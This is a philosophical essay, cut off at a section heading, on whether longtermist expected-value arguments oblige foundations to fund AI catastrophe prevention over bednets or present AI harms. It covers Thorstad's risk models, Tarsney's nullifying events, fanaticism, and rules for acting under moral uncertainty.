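- When a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies and the prerogatives involved are fairly minor, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
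- The most important decisions people face today are like this.
- So in those decisions people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

This turns a ranking into an obligation when combined with the claim that near-best options are those that are near-best for the far future. It also supports the word "requires" in Kessler's complaint, which a ranking alone could not justify.

The opening premise is fairly modest, since it allows that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong however much good they would do. Greaves and MacAskill defend it by pointing out that few people agree with Kant that one must not lie even to save a friend's life, and that in wartime people lose their usual freedom to enjoy luxuries or stay at home with their families. A foundation choosing between two grants seems to fit the premise's conditions well, because neither grant violates anyone's rights and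 the trustees give up nothing of their own by choosing the better one.

Loi and colleagues answer that the argument misunderstands non-consequentialist ethics, because it treats people as bearers of value and not as ends in themselves. They also appeal to rights that act as side-constraints. The appeal to rights is a strong objection to a government that would let its police use a discriminatory system because officials were focused on extinction risk, but a weaker one to a grantmaker. A foundation that declines to pay for an audit of biased hiring software does not violate an applicant's rights, though the employer who runs the software may.

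The best objection concerns whether small benefits to many people can together outweigh a large benefit to one. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, uses a well-known case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think the rescuers should free Jones however many viewers are watching.

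A defender of the stakes argument could say that freeing Jones is the better outcome. Mogensen replies with a series of comparisons. Sparing a much larger group a slightly milder pain would be better than sparing Jones his, sparing an even larger group something slightly milder again would be better still, and so on down to the annoyance of a missed match. If each outcome is better than the one before, an uninterrupted match for enough viewers is better than freeing Jones. Yet the rescuers should still free him, however much value is at stake. Even if they are only permitted to free him, and not required to, high stakes do not always create a duty to do what is best.

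Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, applies the point to a choice much like a funder's. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that cuts the risk of a fatal catastrophe for 100 million people from one in a million to five in ten million. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. But it improves each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, while each patient goes from near-certain death to near-certain life. If tiny claims can't add up to outweigh large ones, Arthur should treat the patients.

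Greaves and MacAskill think this reasoning proves too much. When a Briton decided whether to fight in the Second World War, the expected benefit to any other single person was tiny, yet in at least some cases of this kind people clearly have a duty to act. They concede in a footnote, however, that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, as Arthur's choice does. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, concludes that longtermists would do better to argue against such views than to accommodate them. Heikkinen reports that views allowing only some adding-up have considerable support among philosophers but face severe problems in cases involving risk.

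The objection is good, but it is an awkward basis for a promise to fund both kinds of work. Curran argues that it undermines both the obligation and the permission to fund long-term projects, so a foundation that used it to justify spending on present harms might have to stop funding AI safety. It also favours some work on present harms over other work. Paying a lawyer for a man arrested on a false facial-recognition match greatly helps one identifiable person, while an audit that slightly improves the chances of 50,000 job applicants looks more like Arthur's research. Whether the objection counts against AI safety also depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a billion dollars removes a hundredth of that risk, the chance of survival rises by one in a thousand for everyone alive, which is 2,000 times what Arthur's research offers.

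A funder who wants to pay for both would find the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's view more convenient. Unruh holds that the duty to help others is limited from the start, so that people must help often enough but have latitude about whom to help and how. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a forum post, quotes this view and attacks it with an example. One button supports the arts, another averts a genocide, and only the first one pressed will work. Surely nobody may press the arts button just because they care about music. The post adds that good people want to do more than the minimum that duty demands. That seems especially hard for effective altruist donors to deny, since they have said publicly that they want to do as much good as they can. Even so, the stakes argument requires only a near-best option, which may leave room for a small grant to the lower-ranked cause.

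### Society's budget and the speaker's own

Everything so far concerns the funder pledge. A critic of a society pledge like Hendrycks's could say that the calculation applies to society too, since Greaves and MacAskill present it as a choice about society's resources. If returns are constant at every scale, society should then put all the money it can spare into preventing catastrophe, and nobody who accepts the ranking could sincerely ask it to do anything else.

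But constant returns are far less believable for a whole society than for one foundation. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. They claim only that current spending is far below the right level. Someone can therefore believe that the next dollar should go to AI safety and also that a sensible society would pay for work on both present and catastrophic harms. Salmon's point about fixed totals also applies here. If a government pays for inspections of hiring software by taxing the companies that sell it, the money need not come from work on preventing extinction.

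### Inconsistency and insincerity

A promise is insincere if the person making it does not intend to keep it. A person is inconsistent if their beliefs and intentions cannot all be right together, and people can be inconsistent for years without noticing. The expected-value arithmetic can at most show that the funder is inconsistent. To conclude that the promise is insincere, a critic has to add that the funder has seen where its premises lead and privately intends to follow them.

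Suppose a foundation endorses *The case for strong longtermism*, promises to fund work on both present and catastrophic AI harms, and then does so. It may not have thought its principles through, but it has kept its promise. A foundation that makes the same promise while planning to spend nothing on present harms is insincere, whether or not it uses expected-value reasoning.

Many ordinary donors behave like the inconsistent foundation. According to Econlib, people often divide their charity badly by the standard of their own moral preferences. If Landsburg is right, a woman who gives $50 to a cancer charity and $50 to a famine appeal has made a mistake, but it would be odd to accuse her of not caring about one of the causes.

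The argument can also be reversed. If a funder that maximises expected value by one measure won't fund both causes, then a funder that sincerely intends to fund both doesn't maximise by that measure, doesn't accept the numbers, or expects returns to fall. Torres's remark about longtermists who give money to fight poverty suggests that they don't base every decision on the size of the future, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that their concern for people now is a pretence. Elsewhere, Torres distinguishes "moderate" longtermism, which Salon (2022) attributes to MacAskill's popular book, from a "radical" kind. The five-step argument applies to people who let expected value over the whole future decide every grant, so a critic has to show that a given funder is one of them.

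Some members of the effective altruism movement openly reject the promise. After Gebru criticised AI safety and longtermism on Twitter, a member of the movement replied that of course effective altruists should also work on the harms technology does now. A commenter on a forum for effective altruists called this an unnecessary concession and "not at all obvious". The commenter thought people vastly overstate such harms, and would have been very surprised if any credible cost-benefit analysis ranked them above poverty, factory farming and existential risk.

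This is what critics suspect longtermists of thinking, but the comment proves very little, because it is one person's opinion and someone else made the concession. Two of the three causes the commenter ranked above present AI harms concern people and animals alive now, so the low ranking didn't depend on trillions of future lives. Another commenter in the same discussion had never heard anyone seriously propose choosing a tiny cut in extinction risk over lifting a billion people out of poverty. Neither comment is good evidence of what any foundation intends to do with its money.

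## Whether the benefit ratio is really astronomical

A funder can maximise expected value and still pay for work on both kinds of harm if R is modest. If AI safety does five times as much good per dollar as bednets, it may lose that lead once the best safety projects are funded. A lead of 4 × 10¹³, which is Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, would survive almost any fall in returns. Most of that number comes from the 10²⁴ people they expect to live in the future. Critics who accept expected-value reasoning have therefore asked how long the future will last and whether anything a funder does now will still matter in it.

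### A future that stays dangerous

An estimate of the future population should account for the chance that humanity survives this century but dies out in a later one. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) calculates how much this chance lowers the estimate if the risk of extinction remains high.

Suppose every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century brings the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity collects the value of a century only by surviving it. The expected value of the future is then

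V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a funder cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does nothing about later risks.

1. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r.
2. If humanity survives, it gains this century's value, v, and still has a future worth V ahead of it. Together these come to v + V = v/r.
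3. The cut is therefore worth f × r × v/r = f × v.

The risk cancels out because a higher risk gives the funder more danger to remove but shortens the future being protected by an exactly offsetting amount. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating it is worth only one century.

Thorstad doesn't compare this with bednets, but Greaves and MacAskill's inputs make the comparison easy. They suppose that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI. If AI is the only danger and ten billion people live in each century, the money is worth 1% of a century, or 100 million lives. That is 10 lives per $100, which makes R 400. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% per century, the same $1 billion still lowers the total risk by 1 in 100,000, but the future it protects is worth only v/r, or 50 billion lives. The money then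 saves 500,000 lives, or 0.05 per $100, and R is 2. The ratio falls from 40 trillion to 2 because this calculation assumes that every century is as dangerous as pessimists think this one is.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, since more people could live in them. Thorstad tries several rates of growth in value. For each rate, the table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

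| Value of the Nth century from now | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| N times today's | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| N² times | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| N³ times | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if settlers spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. Growth produces enormous values on the right of the table, where the risk is low, and fairly small ones on the left. This is awkward for people who think extinction is likely, because they also tend to think preventing it is astronomically valuable. It doesn't help them much if a funder can make every future century safer. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in all centuries is worth five-ninths of a century.

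### The time of perils

The standard reply is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which people have the technology to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. If they get through it, they may be safe for a very long time. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the safe future after it is worth S. Cutting this century's risk by f is then worth

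f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S.

The first part is always less than one century. The second part is the improvement in this century's odds of survival, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. It can be huge if the safe future is very valuable (large S) and the danger is short (small N). If the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 160 centuries when the danger lasts for two centuries, 3 when it lasts for twenty and a tenth of a century when it lasts for fifty.

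Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

The later risk also has to be very low. Even the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's three population estimates, 10¹⁴, amounts to 10,000 centuries with ten billion people in each. Humanity could expect to last that long only if the risk fell to about 1 in 10,000 per century. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the total risk this century at one in six, and the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes alone at about 1 in 10,000, so human-made risks would have to fall almost to zero.

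Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this:

- Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a steep fall in risk. Several countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so uniting all countries would give their leaders at most twenty times as many people to protect.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner has an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But the danger in this model comes from consumption, while most pessimists fear new technology, and the result requires societies to divide their resources optimally.
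- Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid. It would do much less against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably deal with a few colonists on Mars.

These are good objections, but Thorstad deliberately sets aside the version of the reply that matters most for AI, which is that a well-controlled superintelligence might end the time of perils by managing every other risk. Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, describes a common feeling among longtermists that within a hundred years AI will either end civilisation or solve all its problems. If they are right, N is 1 and S could be arbitrarily large.

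*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post, argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-certainty that the risk will never fall to almost nothing. Suppose a funder thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that safe AI leads to a future with 10²⁴ people. The expected population is still 10¹⁸, and R is still 40 million. So R stays enormous unless the funder is extremely sure that the future will stay dangerous, but its size depends on a possibility the funder may consider very unlikely.

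### Effects that fade

Thorstad's argument concerns how long humanity will last. A related worry is that even a successful intervention may stop making a difference long before humanity dies out. Tarsney models this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* and chooses most of the inputs to be unfavorable to longtermism.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would yield about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in full health. Reducing existential risk would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. To estimate the increase, Tarsney supposes that devoting all human labour for a thousand years to survival would raise that chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

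After those thousand years, something may happen that cancels the difference the money made. Humanity may die out anyway in a later catastrophe. If it had already died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from space to take its place. Tarsney calls these *exogenous nullifying events*. If events of either kind occur at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has occurred after t years is e^(−rt). The value of the intervention therefore shrinks over time as it would under a discount rate, even though Tarsney cares about future people as much as present ones.

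In the simpler version of the model, humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion QALYs a year. The $1 million is worth 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion = 0.00012 QALYs for every year that the difference lasts. To match 10,000 QALYs from public health, the difference has to last about 83 million years on average, so the nullifying rate must be below 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, and suspects that the yearly chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth is by itself higher than that.

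The result changes in the other version, where people start to settle the stars in 3022, at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports an average of 300 million people. Existential-risk spending then does more good than public health spending if nullifying events happen less than once every 7,400 years on average, a rate of 0.000135 a year. Because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, the advantage grows quickly as the rate falls. At 1 in 10,000 a year, existential-risk spending is 3.3 times as good as public health spending, and at 1 in 100,000 it is 33,000 times as good.

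Tarsney notes that most published estimates of today's extinction risk imply at least 1 in 10,000 a year. If the far future were that dangerous, the longtermist option would at best win narrowly. But 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is a very low estimate of what $1 million can do. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times as much. With their figure in the Earth-bound version, the longtermist option wins whenever the rate is below 0.6% a year, and at 1 in 10,000 a year R is about 60. This calculation treats surviving the century as surviving the millennium, which favors the longtermist option. A ratio of 60 is large by the standards of ordinary charity, but far smaller than 40 trillion.

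Tarsney then argues that picking a single rate is a mistake, because nobody knows the right one and the optimistic possibilities dominate the average. Suppose a funder gives a 1-in-1,000 chance to space settlement and, if it happens, a 1-in-1,000 chance to a nullifying rate of at most one event per million years. The existential-risk spending is then at least 47 times as good as public health, even with Tarsney's very low estimate of what the money achieves. If the funder also gives a one-in-a-million chance to a future in which settlers surround stars with computers that run happy minds, R is at least 160 billion.

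An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the chance of this last scenario might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident, but admits that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. That 160 billion depends on odds of about one in a trillion, even before accounting for how unlikely the money is to prevent a catastrophe. A funder can accept every step of the calculation and still feel that something is wrong with it.

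### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*, which means preferring a tiny chance of a payoff to a certain large benefit whenever the payoff is large enough. A funder who rejects fanaticism might try to lower R by ignoring very small chances.

Tarsney proposes testing how far a choice depends on improbable extreme outcomes by removing each option's best and worst outcomes, a little probability at a time, until the ranking changes. On some reasonable assumptions, the advantage of the longtermist option may depend on outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. On more optimistic assumptions, a funder might have to ignore outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻⁸ or more before public health ranked higher. Two funders with the same rule about small probabilities could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about space travel.

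Consistently ignoring small chances is also hard. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas show this with a series of trades. Suppose a doctor can save one life for certain, and someone offers her a 99.9% chance of saving ten instead. She should surely accept. She is then offered a chance 99.9% as large of saving a hundred, which looks like just as good a trade. Each further trade multiplies the number of lives by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 20,000 trades, the doctor has about 1 chance in 490 million of saving 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ people, and will almost certainly save nobody.

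She has three options. She can accept the final gamble, which is fanaticism. She can refuse one of the trades, giving up ten times as many lives to avoid a very slightly lower chance of success. Or she can say that each trade was an improvement but that the final gamble is no better than the certain life she started with. Beckstead and Thomas find all three hard to believe.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts the gamble because the alternatives seem worse. Wilkinson argues, for example, that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on distant events they can't affect. Whether a donor should buy nets or fund AI safety could then depend on how well life is going in another galaxy. This result is strange, but so is the doctor's, and it isn't obvious which one a foundation should prefer. Tarsney has developed a rule that lets people ignore tiny chances in some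 cases. It probably still requires them to put existential risk first when that has the higher expected value, but Tarsney calls the $1 million choice a borderline case.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the chances are not tiny for society as a whole. On their figures, $100 reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in a trillion, but $1 billion reduces it by 1 in 100,000. Drivers wear seat belts to avoid much smaller risks. If every donor declined to give $100 because it was too small to matter, nobody would pay for a $1 billion programme made up of ten million such contributions. A large foundation can't use this excuse, because it might spend the $1 billion by itself.

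This is a good answer to the worry that the money probably won't prevent a catastrophe. It does less to address the other small probability in the calculation, the chance that the future is astronomically large, which doesn't depend on spending. Suppose a foundation would act on a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe but refuses to count space settlement or digital minds. It is left with Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10¹⁴ future people and a ratio of 4,000, or less if Thorstad is right about later risks. Rejecting fanaticism can therefore reduce R by a factor of ten billion, but it still leaves AI safety ahead of bednets.

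### What bednets do for the far future

R would also fall if helping people now did more good than the benchmark suggests. Greaves and MacAskill count only the lives that nets save in the near term, but a malaria programme also trains staff, improves health research and changes how its donors think about distant strangers, all of which could affect the far future.

*Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness* (Tomasik 2014) argues that such effects rule out gigantic ratios. Tomasik suspects that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and calls a difference of 10³⁰ "almost impossible". If the far future is valuable enough to outweigh everything else, then most of the value of bednets also comes from their effects on it. Suppose a dollar spent on nets improves the far future just a millionth as much as a dollar spent on AI safety. Then R is at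 most a million, however many people the future holds.

Tomasik gives an example in which charity A does 1,000 times as much good as charity B on its main goal, scoring 1,000 against 1. On three other kinds of effect, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is only about 147 times as good overall.

People also move between causes. Tomasik reasons that if 5% of those who join one cause later move to a second, recruiting for the first should be roughly 5% as valuable as recruiting for the second. By this reasoning, a malaria charity would have some of the value of recruiting for AI safety if it brought people into effective altruism and some of them later took up AI safety. But movement in the other direction would reduce this effect, and buying nets doesn't necessarily recruit anyone.

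A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether many of these indirect effects are good. Tomasik is unsure whether economic growth makes the far future better or worse, and says that charities' effects may differ in sign as well as size. If a net is as likely to harm the far future as to help it, its expected effect is zero, however large the actual effect. Tomasik accepts this. He uses "expected value" to mean the estimate someone would reach after many years of studying a charity, and he expects such study to move most estimates away from zero in one direction or the other. But a funder has to choose before doing the study, and Tomasik agrees that the money should go to a charity with an expected value of 1,000 today over one with an expected value of 0.

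Funders who like bednets also have a motive to believe that nets are good for the far future. Gregory Lewis, a doctor in the effective altruism movement, warned against such "suspicious convergence" in the essay from which Greaves and MacAskill borrowed the phrase. The best option for one goal is rarely also the best for a very different one, so a charity that evaluators chose because it saves children from malaria is unlikely to be the best way to influence the next million years. If a funder supported nets before hearing about longtermism and then concludes that longtermism favours nets too, it should suspect itself of rationalising.

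The warning doesn't refute Tomasik, who only needs nets to be within a factor of 100 or so of the best option, but it does mean that a funder who wants to help the far future by helping people now should look for the present-day project that does this best. That probably won't be nets. Work on present AI harms might do better. Loi and colleagues argue that surveillance and other rights violations weaken democracies and so make catastrophe more likely, which is a reason to think at least some of that work would. But nobody has put a number on this effect, so a funder can't yet use it to work out whether R is 10 or 10 million.

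### Counting only people alive now

A funder can avoid most of these problems by counting only the eight billion people alive now. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, AI safety spending then saves 0.008 lives per $100, about a third as many as bednets, so the funder should buy nets. Greaves and MacAskill don't make this comparison.

This result depends on assuming a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 1%, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the money saves 800,000 lives, or 0.08 per $100, about three times as many as nets. The two options are equal when the chance is about 0.3%. But if $1 billion removes only a thousandth of a 1% risk, AI safety again saves 0.008 lives per $100, fewer than nets. Counting years of life would also favor nets somewhat, because they mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

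On these assumptions, the ranking depends on the chance of an AI catastrophe and the fraction of that risk that money can remove, not on how many people might live in the future. Experts dispute both numbers. Someone who shares Hubinger's view of the danger should put AI safety first if money can still remove the same fraction of the risk, while someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 should probably give to malaria charities.

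Alexander similarly calculates that reducing the risk of an apocalypse by one in a million is worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through the charities GiveWell recommends. Such a reduction would cost $100 million on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, which is too expensive by Alexander's standard. But Alexander thinks $30 million could probably buy much more than a one-in-a-million reduction, and doubts that longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the next hundred years would often disagree in practice.

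To make them disagree, Alexander has to invent a choice between certainly lifting a billion people out of poverty and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for people alive now, and only the longtermist has a clear reason to prefer preventing the war. Funders rarely face such a clear-cut choice. Alexander therefore prefers to tell people that AI might kill them and everyone they know, without first asking them to care about the year 30,000. Matthew Yglesias argues similarly in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

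MacAskill, in a comment on Alexander's post, calls this agreement between longtermists and everyone else "a very fragile state of affairs". As more money goes into preventing catastrophe, the cheapest opportunities may disappear, and people who care only about the present would then have reason to stop while longtermists continued. MacAskill also points out that people alive now might gain enormously from advanced AI, and may want to build it faster if they think the danger is small compared with the benefits. A calculation that counts only the lives a catastrophe would take leaves out these benefits, which could favour less caution for someone who expects AI to cure their diseases.

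The most detailed case of this kind is Shulman and Thornley's (2024) *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, which argues that governments should spend much more on preventing AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war "even if future generations do not matter at all". It starts from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%, which works out at 1.85% per decade.

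Shulman and Thornley count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion of the world's roughly nine billion people. They estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. More than half of that risk comes from AI, and they admit that the AI estimate is the most speculative of their three risk estimates.

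Shulman and Thornley want governments to apply the cost-benefit analysis they already use for other policies. They think this would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy, and that voters would accept it. They reject the usual longtermist argument as a guide for democracies because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now for minuscule reductions in risk. Longtermists could still try to persuade the public to pay for extras such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

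But AI safety passes a government's cost-benefit test much more easily than it beats bednets. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at $10 million or more, while GiveWell estimated that nets save a life for $4,000. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, AI safety saves a life somewhere in the world for $12,500. Even if the US government counted only its own 340 million people, the cost would be about $300,000 per life. The government should clearly pay that, while a foundation that wanted to save as many living people as possible should buy nets. Shulman and Thornley's argument therefore strongly supports the society pledge, but it doesn't show how a foundation should rank its own grants.

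Shulman and Thornley's paper, which argues from the interests of present people, became a chapter in the 2025 book *Essays on Longtermism*, where it appears alongside Greaves and MacAskill's argument. Shulman and Thornley both write about AI risk, and Shulman has advised Open Philanthropy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic AI safety researchers, put the danger to living people in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics who say that concern about AI catastrophe depends on counting trillions of future lives also have to address these arguments.

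Counting only living people makes R modest, but this does more to justify funding bednets than to justify keeping a promise to address present AI harms. Suppose AI safety is three times as good per dollar as nets, and nets are ten times as good as auditing hiring software. If returns on safety work fall until it is no better than nets, the next dollar should go to nets. The audit would still be only a tenth as good per dollar as either, so the funder would need some other reason to pay for it.

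## Moral uncertainty as a reason to divide the money

One such reason is doubt about the standard by which the audit ranks so low. Comparing grants by lives saved per dollar makes sense only if lives saved are what matters, and adding up lives over a million years makes sense only if people who don't exist yet count as much as people who do. A funder may find both assumptions plausible without being sure of either. Committing all of a foundation's money on the basis of them then looks reckless, so paying for some work on present harms looks like ordinary caution.

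The doubt is reasonable because philosophers have proved that every theory in population ethics, which studies choices that affect who will exist, has some consequence that is very hard to accept. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), Greaves and Ord conclude that an honest inquirer has to be uncertain which theory is best. Whether an uncertain funder should divide its money depends on the rule it uses for acting under moral uncertainty.

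### Credence times stakes

The most popular rule for acting under moral uncertainty is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which treats moral doubt like doubt about facts, such as the weather. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use *choiceworthiness* to mean how strong a moral theory's reasons for an option are. A person's *credence* in a theory is how confident she is in it. To follow the rule, she multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.

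Suppose a foundation is 99% confident in a *person-affecting view*, on which creating a new person is neither good nor bad, and 1% confident that future lives count as much as present ones. To favor bednets in the comparison, assume that AI safety is worthless on the person-affecting view, and use the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's population estimates.

1. If future lives count, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives. Multiplied by 1%, that is 1 life.
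2. On either view, $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives.
3. AI safety therefore beats nets by 1 ÷ 0.025, or 40 to 1.

The two causes tie when the credence multiplied by 100 equals 0.025, which is a credence of 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. In general, the break-even credence is 1/R. With Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future population, it is 1 in 40 trillion. Even on the smallest estimate, the foundation should buy nets only if it is more than 99.97% sure that future people don't count, which is close to certainty.

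Moral doubt matters more if R is small. If every century is as dangerous as pessimists think this one is, R is about 2, and the foundation should buy nets unless its credence in the future-lives view is above 50%. Other moral doubts might also strengthen the case for nets. MacAskill and colleagues argue that even someone fairly confident that a benefit matters equally whoever gets it should give some extra weight to the badly off, because benefits to them count for more on some reasonable theories, and no reasonable theory gives extra weight to the well-off. That could outweigh an R of 2, though hardly an R of 4,000. In all these cases, moral doubt can change which cause the foundation chooses, but the foundation still spends all its money on that one cause.

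Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, show this with a donor called Jane. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming pills is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d per cent of her money to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

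0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

The total rises with every dollar given to deworming, so Jane should give everything to deworming. If soup kitchens were ten times as choiceworthy on the second theory instead of five, the total would be 460 − 1.2d, and she should give everything to soup kitchens.

The rule sometimes recommends a compromise. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters and has three ways of using a medicine. The first is right if chimpanzees don't matter and extremely wrong if they do, the second is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. She should choose the third, although she is certain it is not the best option. Dividing a budget is different because, if returns are constant, an even split does only half as much good as the best option on each view. Its expected choiceworthiness therefore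 always lies between that of giving everything to one cause and that of giving everything to the other.

MacAskill and colleagues accept the rule mainly because moral uncertainty seems to be just one more kind of uncertainty. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the 1,000th digit of π is a 7. The answer is a necessary truth, as many philosophers think moral truths are, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for the bet. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She knows that she shouldn't eat a person but is unsure whether a chicken is one. She can't tell whether her uncertainty is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which capacities make something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which it is before she could decide what to eat.

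### Why large populations take over

The view to which the foundation gave 1% credence prevailed because so many lives were at stake on that view. Greaves and Ord show that this happens systematically. On the *total view*, a population is better the more total welfare it contains. On a *critical-level view*, an extra life improves things only if its welfare is above a certain level. As the number of lives at stake grows, someone who weights theories by credence and stakes comes under increasing pressure to do what these views recommend, even if her credence in them is low.

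Comparing the total view with the *average view*, on which only average welfare matters, shows why. Adding a million times as many happy people makes a million times as much difference on the total view. On the average view the stakes level off, because adding people can't raise the average above the level of the happiest lives.

However, if most future lives would fall below the critical level, a huge future would be extremely bad on the critical-level view, and the same arithmetic would count against protecting it. Someone also has to decide how much welfare on the total view counts as much as a given change on the average view, and MacAskill and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on this exchange rate. If the rate makes the stakes equal on both views in a world with one person, the total view determines almost every real decision about population, but if it makes them equal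 in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view does. For any fixed rate, the total view determines the decision once the population is large enough, but 10²⁴ people may not be enough.

The foundation with 99% credence in a person-affecting view can less easily dispute the exchange rate between its two views, because saving a child from malaria is good on both and seems like a natural common unit. To overturn the 40 to 1 result, the foundation would have to claim that saving that child matters about 40 times as much on the person-affecting view as on the other, and it would need a reason for this besides disliking the result.

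So if the funder maximises expected choiceworthiness, the reply from moral uncertainty fails. It even makes the critics' case easier, because they no longer have to show that the funder lets the size of the future decide every grant, which is hard to do if its staff sometimes express doubts. Under this rule, a funder with only a small credence in longtermism should put all its money into the same work as a convinced one.

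### Five ways to spend $100 million

To divide the money, a foundation needs a rule that limits how much the stakes on one theory can count. A foundation that ignored stakes and followed its favourite theory would also spend everything on one cause, and its choice would depend on how finely it divided the theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) gives the example of someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If she divides utilitarianism into ten versions with 9% each, egoism becomes her favourite, and she may have to do something she is 90% sure is wrong.

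Suppose a foundation with $100 million has 60% credence in a present-focused view, which favours bednets, and 40% in a longtermist view, which favours AI safety. Returns are constant, and each cause is worthless on the view that favours the other. The table compares expected choiceworthiness with four rules that reduce the influence of stakes.

| Rule | How the foundation decides | Bednets | AI safety |
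|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | It multiplies each view's scores by its credence and adds them up | $0 | $100 million |
| Variance normalisation | It first rescales both sets of scores so that they are equally spread out | $100 million | $0 |
| Moral parliament | It imagines delegates for each view who bargain and then vote | $100 million, unless the delegates make a deal | $0, unless the delegates make a deal |
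| Nash bargaining | It maximises a weighted product of the gains on each view | $60 million | $40 million |
| Property rights | It imagines an owner for each view, who can spend or trade a share of the money | $60 million | $40 million |

Only the last two rules divide the money in proportion to credence here, and the bargaining rule does so only if the foundation chooses a suitable starting point.

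### Variance normalisation

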